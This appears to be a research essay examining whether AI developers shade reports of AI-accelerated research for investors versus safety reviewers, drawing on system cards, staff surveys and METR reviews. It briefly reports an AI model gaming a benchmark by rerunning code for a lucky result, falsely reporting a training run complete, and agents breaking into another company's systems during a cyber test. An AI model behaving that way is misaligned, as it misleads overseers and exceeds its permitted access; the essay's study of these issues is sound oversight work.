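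Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, tested whether companies acted on that reason. She studied 23 companies in five industries that the commission had investigated. She used earlier years to estimate how each company's accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash flow, normally moved with its sales and the amount of plant and equipment it owned. She then compared this prediction with the accruals reported around the time of the investigation. In the year the commission completed its work, reported accruals were significantly lower than predicted, which made profits look smaller. She found no clear sign of this in the year before or after. Teoh, Welch and Wong later adapted her method for their study of companies going public.

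The sample is small, and an industry that asks for protection may really be in trouble. A struggling company might have good reasons to write off unsold stock or unpaid bills, and the method could misclassify this as manipulation. But the timing supports Jones's explanation, since a company in real difficulty would probably show signs of it for more than one year.

The two accounting studies suggest that managers will raise a reported figure for one audience and lower it for another, as far as the rules allow. The comparison with AI developers works best for timing. A manufacturer needed to report low profits only while the commission was deciding. Similarly, a developer that waited six months to admit it had crossed a threshold would have had six more months to build the safeguards at its own pace, and it could say afterwards that the facts had changed.

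The two cases differ in who makes the decision, which weakens the comparison. The manufacturers had to persuade an independent commission with audited accounts. An AI developer applies its own rule to its own unaudited evidence, so it doesn't have to deceive anybody. Its staff only have to settle each doubtful point in the convenient direction, which they could do without noticing. Jones's result therefore shows that this kind of incentive can change a reported figure, but not how much it changes the figures at Anthropic or OpenAI.

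### Costly thresholds that developers did declare

Developers do not always avoid expensive admissions, and have made some in biology and cybersecurity. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. It described this as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, also as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High capability model in cybersecurity.

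OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra had greater consequences for the company. On 7 August OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its framework requires a halt. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It planned to restrict the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at launch, and later to extend access through a programme for people who defend computer systems.

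Part of this delay had another cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI imposed the two-week pause in response to the break-in and would presumably have tightened security anyway. OpenAI also never stopped all work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on the day of the formal rating it announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rule called for a halt but led to several weeks of partial delay, because OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards met the standard.

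These ratings are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a real burden on uncertain grounds, but they are weaker evidence about research automation.

Outsiders can test a model's cyber or biological skills much more easily than they can test how much it speeds up a company's research. Someone can give a model a set of software flaws and count how many it exploits. To measure the research speedup, an evaluator needs the company's internal records, its unreleased models and its staff's time. According to an online critique of OpenAI's red line, outside bodies evaluated the biological and cyber risks of GPT-5.5, and self-improvement was the only tracked category in its system card with no external evaluators. OpenAI would have found it harder to give a low cyber rating if government testers had reached a high one.

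A limit on cyber skills also affects different people than a limit on automated research would. When OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber skills, some customers lose a feature, but OpenAI can still sell them the rest of the model. A limit on automated research would take away a tool that OpenAI itself uses to compete. A high cyber rating may even appeal to customers who want a strong model to protect their systems, whereas nobody outside the company can buy its faster research directly.

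An understated speedup is also easier to hide than an understated cyber capability. If somebody uses a model in a major attack, people will ask why the developer rated its cyber skills so low. No single event is likely to expose an understated research speedup. A better model will arrive sooner than expected, but the developer can attribute that to extra computing power.

In April 2025, in its first system card under the current framework, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini were below High in every category, including self-improvement. That was plausible for models of that time. The next section covers OpenAI's self-improvement tests of Astra and compares its public statements.

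### How Anthropic made an admission cheaper

In early 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to set out the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and so did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

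Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions had included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place, though it could reduce the risk by temporary means if it could not put the full safeguards in place immediately.

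The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It now sets itself public goals for safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" but not hard commitments. Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic, relayed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, because it gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

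Critics were right that Anthropic had weakened its promise, but it had also weakened its motive to deny a crossing. Suppose that a developer cares only about money. Admitting a crossing costs it *C*. If it denies the crossing, there is a probability *p* that someone finds out, which would cost it *D* in lost trust, lawsuits and customers. It does better by denying the crossing whenever

*p* × *D* < *C*

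If admitting a large speedup would force a halt costing $5 billion and exposure would cost $20 billion, the developer gains by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the admission only commits it to $500 million of safety projects, it gains by staying silent only when that chance is below 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and real people have other motives, but a stricter rule that a company enforces on itself gives it a stronger reason to misjudge the evidence.

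Under its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has crossed the threshold or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also promised to delay if all of its competitors at this level have strong safeguards and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic is therefore now constrained less by admitting a large speedup than by admitting a large lead. It told investors that AI-assisted research was strengthening its "leadership position", but it can believe that and still doubt that its lead is large enough to trigger a delay.

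### The November declaration

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared in a second amendment to its prospectus that it had crossed its research-automation threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Eight days before the declaration, it had told investors only that it might soon reach the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

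A developer determined to understate its speedup could have waited for observed results. Its definition lets it count progress that it expects, but expectations are easy to dispute. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence consists of lagging indicators. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, so a developer that waited for them would have decided too late.

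By then, the admission also imposed few new burdens on Anthropic. The company had launched its ambitious security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met its goal for testing safeguards internally on 6 October. METR had already reviewed the automated-research section of the August report. The declaration itself did not oblige Anthropic to stop training unless it also concluded that one of the conditions for delay applied.

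Anthropic still delayed training. Later in November, Amodei announced that it had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that Anthropic keeps its figures low to avoid slowing down, although it chose the length of the delay itself, and six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended halt.

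The declaration came five days after METR published its finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to buyers who could sue over a misleading prospectus. Outside scrutiny and legal risk therefore gave Anthropic more reason to disclose around the same time that the rewrite made disclosure easier, and we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more. OpenAI would still have a duty to halt if it crossed its Critical threshold, so it would have more to lose from a similar admission.

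## Do developers give different accounts to different audiences?

A developer may want investors to believe in a large speedup and safety reviewers to believe in a small one, but it would have trouble telling them different things because it makes most of its statements in public. Investors can read a system card and safety researchers can read a prospectus, so critics would soon notice if a company gave two different numbers for the same thing. Economists have worked out when people in this position stay honest, and their answer suggests what to look for in developers' documents.

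### One statement heard by two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows something that two listeners would like to know. Talk is "cheap" because making a statement has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can verify it. The listeners know the speaker's motives, so they believe a statement only if the speaker would have no reason to make it if it were false.

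As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a developer's speedup is either large or small, and that only the developer knows which. If investors believe it is large, the developer raises more money. The extra money is worth $10 billion to the developer if the speedup really is large, but only $5 billion if it is small, because later results will disappoint investors and the share price will fall, which hurts the founders and staff who kept their shares. If safety reviewers believe the speedup is large, the developer must spend $6 billion on safeguards and delays, whether or not they are right.

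| | Speedup really is large | Speedup really is small |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if investors believe it is large | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost if safety reviewers believe it is large | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Result of claiming a large speedup in public | +$4 billion | −$1 billion |

If the developer could speak to each audience privately, it would tell investors that the speedup was large and reviewers that it was small, whether it was or not. An audience that understood this would learn nothing from the claim. But if the developer has to make one statement that both audiences hear, it does best by telling the truth, because it gains $4 billion by admitting a large speedup and would lose $1 billion by inventing one. Both audiences can therefore believe the public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

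They also found that adding an audience can stop a conversation from being honest, which they call subversion. Similarly, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report because rivals would read it, so the public learned less than METR did.

Gigler (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*. His company wants investors to think demand for its product is strong and competitors to think it is weak. Investors can put some trust in its unaudited forecasts because any exaggeration that pleased investors would also encourage competitors. Gigler showed that the fear of helping competitors, which is usually assumed to make companies disclose less, can also lead them to disclose more because it makes their disclosures believable.

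This only works if the two pressures are fairly well balanced. In the example, the safeguards have to cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. If they cost $12 billion, the developer always claims a small speedup. If they cost $500 million, it always claims a large one, and nobody should give the claim any weight. The less burdensome safety framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 has this drawback, because it left the company with less to lose by exaggerating a speedup.

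### Different quantities for different readers

The developer in the example makes one statement about one quantity, but a real developer can choose among many. Suppose it announces that its agents work three hours for every hour its staff work, and that its newest model scored below the level that would require stronger safeguards. Both statements are true and public. If investors respond only to the first and safety reviewers only to the second, the developer collects its $10 billion or $5 billion and pays nothing for safeguards, whether the speedup is large or small. Speaking to both audiences then no longer keeps the developer honest, even though it has hidden nothing from either.

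The developer can do this only as long as there is no accepted way to convert hours of agent time into a speedup. If there were, the reviewers could work out the speedup themselves, and the two statements would be equivalent.

We should therefore expect developers to rarely contradict themselves, but to give different audiences different quantities without explaining how they are related. An honest developer might do much the same, because in a system card it has to judge whether a model crosses a threshold, while in a public essay it has to describe how research is changing, and converting one answer into the other is difficult. So this pattern would be only weak evidence that a developer is misleading its readers. Stronger evidence would be that it left out a comparison it could easily have made.

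### Astra's tests

OpenAI published a document of each kind in the first week of September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, based on five tests introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most realistic test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six alignment tasks, in which the model must identify, without being told what to look for, misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI's staff had already found. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was better than Sol but below what OpenAI calls its indicative threshold for High.

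The other four tests cover different parts of the work of building a model:

- In KernelGen 1P, the model writes fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
- In NanoGPT, it has one chip and tries to make a small language model train faster. The score is the fraction of training time it saves, and the best human solution saves 72.38%.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has one chip and five hours to improve a raw open-source model at a skill such as maths or coding. It scores 0 if the model gets no better and 1 if it matches the version that the model's makers tuned themselves.
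- In MLE-Bench Revised, it solves 72 problems from data-science competitions or similar to them.

OpenAI wrote that Astra performed strongly on the first of these and beat Sol on the second. It mentioned the threshold for High only when discussing the bugs.

The bug score is reported to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that because each of the 41 bugs is worth 2.4 percentage points. If we treat those bugs as a random sample of the ones OpenAI's researchers encounter, a score of 32 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 88%. A model near the threshold could land on either side of it by luck.

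It is also unclear how one person would do on the test. Someone at OpenAI eventually fixed each bug in the set, so its researchers have a perfect score as a group, but a single mid-career engineer who was new to the experiments might fix fewer than 32. OpenAI defines High by the benefit of giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant", and a model could be as good as that assistant without matching the researchers' combined record. If that is true of Astra, the test would make it appear to fall short of High when it meets the definition.

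OpenAI called its test results a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more ability. But it also cautioned that success at training a small model does not show that Astra could run the training of a very large one.

For the card, the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills. OpenAI reported no outside tests of self-improvement.

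### The automated research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday comes from the same post. Before June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than its staff. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

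Gear Live (2026), a technology site, objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, made the measurements and graded itself. The same is true of the rating in the system card, so self-grading doesn't explain why one sounds so much more impressive than the other.

OpenAI can claim to have an intern and deny having a mid-career engineer without contradicting itself, because an intern is more junior. But High depends on the model's effect on researchers, not its rank, and some of the evidence in the September post is about that effect. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours, where researchers could get help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. The kind of assistant that defines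 High would probably cause changes like these.

Other evidence supports the lower rating. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That alone might not matter, since people also ask questions while they work. But in the November follow-up, agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks of that length, which is too low a rate for an engineer to be considered "highly performant".

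These results support OpenAI's rating of Astra better than its claim to have an intern, at least if "intern" means someone you could rely on. If agents fail at most jobs that take four to eight hours, they probably fail at a larger share of those that take a few days. But the definition requires only that the system "can" carry out such tasks and sets no success rate, so a system that occasionally completed a three-day task would qualify.

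The results also suggest that OpenAI did not simply pick the weakest evidence for its system card. Astra solved 78% of bugs that had taken people hours or days, whereas agents in ordinary use completed 35% of tasks of a similar length. The gap may exist because the bugs have known solutions, real tasks are often vague, and the ordinary figure may include weaker models. But if OpenAI had wanted to make its models look as weak as possible, it could have put its own researchers' success rates with agents in the card.

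OpenAI did not connect the two documents. In the card's self-improvement section, it didn't mention how much its researchers used agents, although the mid-August figures bear directly on a threshold it defines by the benefit to every researcher. In the body of the September post, it discussed its safety framework in relation to cybersecurity and did not compare its intern with the definition of High. One innocent explanation is that the documents describe different models. OpenAI had restricted internal use of Astra in August, so other models probably did most of the work behind the 3.1 figure. But that should make the comparison more interesting, because if older models already amounted to an intern, readers would want to know how much Astra added.

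The gap left readers to interpret the figure themselves. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that 3.1 might sound like the equivalent of three additional researchers. Tunguz, an investor and blogger, wrote more bluntly that the market hears a threefold gain in productivity, while engineers spend their mornings fixing what agents got wrong overnight. He compared the figure to paying for a second and third shift in a factory, which costs money whether or not the extra shifts produce much.

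OpenAI had warned against this reading and added that some of its measures were easy to collect but hard to interpret. So the main caveat in the system card was that Astra might be more capable than it looked, while the main caveat in the post was that progress might be slower than it looked. To its credit, OpenAI warned in each document against taking the headline too far, though a reader who saw only the headlines would have missed both warnings.

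### Who decided that Claude leads 26% of the work

On 17 September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which contained the 26% figure. Five days later, it launched Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, in which it reported finding no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

The 26% is based on the Epoch AI scale mentioned earlier, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. It works rather like the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

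- AL0 means that AI is not involved.
- AL1 and AL2 cover lighter kinds of assistance.
- AL3, "collaborates", means that AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads", means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.
- AL5 means that AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

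Anthropic placed more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic set these levels. The company sorted about 15,000 research tasks from internal documents, work records and Slack messages from July 2026 into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people at Anthropic did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate copy of Claude read the results and assigned the levels.

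Claude graded its own work, and Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge work that AI produced, as well as the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The grader might favour work done by AI, but the figure could also be wrong because of the records it is based on. Work done with an agent leaves a long written trail, whereas an idea that comes to a researcher on a walk leaves none, so a method that relies on records may give too much weight to work that involves AI.

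The share of work that Claude leads also depends heavily on how the grader separates AL3 from AL4. At least 64% of the work is at AL3. If a slightly more generous grader had moved one in ten of these tasks up a level, the share would have risen from 26% to about 32%. A slightly stricter grader could have lowered it. "Most of a task" and "large parts of a task" are close in meaning, and two careful people could disagree about many cases.

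The rise from under 1% in February is harder to explain by generous grading if Anthropic graded both months the same way. But the choice of tasks could affect the rise. If the company applied its list of July tasks to February, the list would include work that people took up only because AI had made it easy, and omit work that had since disappeared. Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because the rate depends on whether they price last year's purchases or this year's.

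### Whether 26% is compatible with no doubling

An example with invented speeds shows how Anthropic's two findings can both be true. Suppose AI leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and adds nothing to the other 10%, measured by the hours each task would take without AI. Suppose also that the tasks AI leads go ten times faster.

If the collaborative tasks go no faster, all the work takes 2.6% + 64% + 10%, or 76.6%, of the original time, and the speedup is about 1.3x. If they go 1.5 times faster, the speedup is about 1.8x, and if they go three times faster, it is about 2.9x. We can't tell which of these is right from the share of work that AI leads. The speedup depends much more on the 64% that is collaborative, which attracted less attention.

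All three are speedups of people's work, and overall progress speeds up by less than that, as Greenblatt's estimate for a 4x acceleration showed. Anthropic could therefore report that Claude leads a quarter or even half of the work and still be right that progress had not doubled.

The post and Anthropic's system cards agree where they overlap. In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In September, it found no work that Claude did entirely alone. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) included this limit alongside the 26% figure, as did most other coverage.

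The accounts are harder to compare on speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5x or more in the Opus 5.5 card and at about 1.7x in the card for a later Haiku model. The first figure is a lower bound, and the "less than a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August risk report is an upper bound. Even together, these bounds don't show how close Anthropic was to its threshold. A cautious developer may have good reason to state a bound when its estimate is uncertain, but a best guess with a range would be more useful. A later section examines how Anthropic calculated its estimates.

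Journalists again supplied the missing link between the figure and faster research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It may be a sign of that, but the figure describes who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

Anthropic also had reasons other than impressing investors to publish the post. It did so five days after Amodei had called for a slower pace of development, and presented the figures as information for a public that was considering a slowdown. Some of the figures were unflattering. In one week in July, for example, only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, though Anthropic called this a conservative estimate and noted that some safety research needs little computing power. Anthropic also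 promised that outside evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company and monitor measures like these. A large figure for Claude's share of the work is useful both to a company that wants to sell shares and to one that wants governments to worry.

Anthropic declared that it had crossed its research-automation threshold only seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 card. This suggests that the share of work Claude leads was an earlier warning sign than the measure in the card. It does not show that the September finding was wrong, because the declaration rested partly on expected progress. People who had read only the system card would probably have been more surprised by the declaration than those who had also read the post.

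### Answering a narrower question

A developer can also give a safety document a reassuring conclusion by asking a narrow question. In early 2026, Anthropic assessed the risks of automated research for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A model could double every researcher's productivity without being able to replace any of them.

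Anthropic had a reason to ask about full automation, because its policy at the time defined the threshold that way. Its later wording also counts a doubling of progress, which deals with most of METR's objection. It therefore seems more likely that Anthropic chose a poor question and corrected it than that it was avoiding an awkward answer. But Anthropic wrote the policy itself, so having followed it is a weaker excuse than it would be for a company following someone else's rules.

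Google's documents are less useful for this comparison because Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "substantially" faster progress without giving a number. Google could raise its figure for AI-generated code from 75% to 90% next year and still find that it was below the threshold, and it would be almost impossible to show that the two statements conflicted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements are at least definite enough to check against each other.

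### Telling selective emphasis from an honest difference

Neither pair of documents contains a contradiction. OpenAI compared Astra's test results with one standard and its agents' everyday work with a lower one. Anthropic measured who does the work in one document and how fast its models improve in the other. Two-audience theory predicts this pattern if a developer chooses which quantities to report to suit its readers, but people simply answering different questions might have written the same documents.

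It would help to ask developers to report these quantities together and see how they respond. OpenAI could add agent use and success rates to the self-improvement section of each system card, and could state in its public posts how the intern compares with the definition of High. Anthropic could publish its estimate of the speedup whenever it publishes the share of work that Claude leads. This would take little work, as the companies already have the numbers. If a developer's accounts differed only because they answered separate questions, it would have no strong reason to refuse. Repeated refusals would make it look as though it benefited from the confusion, although it might also be worried about giving rivals information.

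OpenAI replaced two older self-improvement tests when it introduced the current five, explaining that models were getting close to the maximum score on one and that some problems on the other had turned out to be impossible under the test conditions. Both are good reasons to replace a test, but a new, harder test also gives a model more room to stay below the threshold, so it matters whether OpenAI set the new test's threshold before it saw how its models scored. A dated record would be enough to show this. For the same reason, Anthropic would do well to set its list of tasks and its instructions to the grader in advance, and to ask people outside the company to regrade a few hundred tasks.

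Consistency over time would be good evidence of honesty because the pressures on a developer change. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly. It would be a good sign if the company still published the index after Claude's share of the work had stopped rising for a few months, even just before the company or its founders sold shares. So far both companies have published rising numbers, which doesn't test them much.

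All of these would show how a developer behaves, but only internal records could show what it intended. Emails or drafts in which someone suggested moving a figure from one document to another because of investors' likely reaction would be strong evidence of selective emphasis. No such records have come to light about either pair of documents, and there may be none. A company's documents can also be inconsistent simply because different teams write them. The people who run safety tests for a system card may not have talked to the people who count agent hours.

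Another approach is for all developers to publish the same quantity, which would leave them less room to choose what to report. In November, OpenAI proposed perplexity for this purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it has not seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and its recent models have gone below 0.8. OpenAI admitted that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

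A developer can't easily present this measure as large to one reader and small to another. But developers would have to agree on the same test material before anyone could compare their scores. The measure also covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out later improvements, which have been large in recent years. And it shows how good a developer's models are becoming but not why, so someone would still have to work out how much of the improvement was due to AI.

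## How far can employees' own estimates be trusted?

Anthropic has relied heavily on its staff to estimate how much AI contributes to its research. Its uplift figure of about 4x came from a staff poll, and a survey of 16 employees was its main evidence in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated research tests that these tests could no longer show it was below that threshold.

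Employees are in some ways well placed to judge how much AI speeds up their work, because they use models that outsiders have never seen and know which projects mattered. But they have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### Three surveys that are hard to compare

The estimates in Anthropic's published surveys have grown over time. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* summarises the earliest of the three below, from August 2025. The other two appeared in system cards, and Anthropic discussed the last one again in its June essay.

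| Survey | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 50% (1.5x) |
| February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% (2.5x) and a median of 100% (2x) |
| March 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | about 4x |

Employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.5x to 4x in seven months. Some of the rise is probably real, because the models improved a great deal. But Anthropic changed how it chose respondents, worded questions and averaged answers each time.

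In earlier surveys for its system cards, Anthropic asked only power users, the people who get the most out of Claude. For Opus 4.6, it also surveyed people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, and reported that their estimates were more modest. Anthropic pointed out that power users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but also that people who rarely use a model can't say much about what it can do.

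The questions also differed. For Mythos Preview, staff compared their productivity with what it would be without AI. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic mentioned only the uplift "from the use of" the model. An employee who had been using Opus 4.5 the month before could have taken that to mean the gain over no AI or the gain over Opus 4.5, which would be much smaller.

The type of average matters too. The 152% is an ordinary mean, which one very large answer can pull up. If all 16 people gave an estimate, someone who answered 700% supplied more than a quarter of the total. Without that answer, the mean would be about 115%, or a little under 2.2x. For Mythos Preview, where the answers varied widely, Anthropic used a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root. If two people answer 2x and 8x, their ordinary mean is 5x and their geometric mean is 4x. The geometric mean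 is never higher than the ordinary mean, so Anthropic reported the more cautious figure. The earlier 2.5x is an ordinary mean and the 4x for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, so the two are not comparable. According to the June essay, the median for Mythos Preview was also about 4x, so it is fairer to compare the medians, which rose from 2x to about 4x.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, complained in April that the Mythos Preview card left out the exact poll question and how long people had spent on it. He wondered whether the poll mostly captured people's general impression of the model, whatever definition of uplift it used. He believed Anthropic employees who had thought about the subject in some detail put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Anthropic later published more about the question, but its instruction to count only projects that people would have worked on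 regardless helps only if they kept it in mind while answering a poll on Slack.

### What METR found wrong with the February survey

In February, Anthropic also asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it. It reported that none thought so. METR, which saw the questions, examined this result in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

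The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is a stricter tier of safeguards in Anthropic's framework, and according to its first line, the survey was a main input in ruling that tier out or in. Staff therefore knew that a "yes" could bring new burdens on the company. They also knew which answer Anthropic expected, because the most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this wording pushed staff towards rating the model as less capable, but considered the problem minor.

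It considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. Even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model could replace a researcher. The options make the result look more reassuring than it is, although they don't push anyone's answer up or down.

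Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Three thought a replacement was likely with improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with these, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

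Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could make the risk look too low, even though checking surprising answers is sensible. Suppose that three of the five had misunderstood the question, and that two of the other eleven had misunderstood it in the opposite direction. Correcting only those three would leave two people who thought a replacement was likely, but correcting everyone would leave four. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

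One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be right but does not make the answer a "no". METR thought Anthropic should have reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and that one had not directly answered. It expected Anthropic to correct its risk report. Anthropic had also asked staff about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software but left out the word "modest" in the risk report. Both choices made the result sound more reassuring than the answers justified.

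The small sample makes the result imprecise but doesn't bias it in either direction. Even if 16 people chosen at random all say no, about one in six of the whole staff might say yes. METR also doubted that staff could accurately estimate AI's effect on their work. It was especially doubtful of their estimates of what a model could do with better tools when they had spent little time with it. Inexperience would probably lead them to underrate the model, although enthusiasm for a new release could have the opposite effect.

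METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. METR relied mainly on its own tests, and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately given it further evidence that supported the conclusion.

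A developer that judges a model before releasing it cannot draw on months of public experience. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so outsiders had much less experience with that model.

### How people can be honestly wrong

Most of the flaws in the February survey made Opus 4.6 look less capable, but the best evidence suggests that people overestimate their own productivity.

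In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about a fifth, but their working time had actually increased by about a fifth when they could use AI. METR (2026) puts the average overestimate of the time saved at 40 percentage points.

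The developers were working on their own projects and owned no shares in AI companies. The trial is therefore good evidence that people can overestimate how much AI speeds up their work even when they have no motive to.

Employees at Anthropic could overestimate how much an agent helps them, because some of the problems it causes appear only later. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card describes a session in which a user asked the model to make some code faster. The model went on to run about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. In another session, it reported that a training run was complete when it was not. Anyone who believed the model's reports would have overrated it until somebody found these mistakes.

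In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries were the model reliably carrying out a person's idea. People may also judge a new model mainly by the tasks it has just sped up, before they notice which tasks are now holding them back.

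The 2025 trial used early-2025 tools, and its developers already knew their code well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than most people. It therefore doesn't show that AI slows down Anthropic's researchers today. Its evidence that people misjudge uplift may still apply, but METR knows of no other study that collected both estimates and measurements of the same quantity from the same people. Surveys have generally given higher estimates than experiments, but most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys since then, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

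METR ran a second trial covering late 2025, but it warns that both trials are hard to interpret. People take on different work when they have AI, and the tasks in the trials were plausibly between what the developers would have done with AI and what they would have done without it. Such trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because participants have to do more of the work themselves when they are randomly assigned to work without AI. METR's later pilot, which compared two models, doesn't show whether people judge their own uplift correctly.

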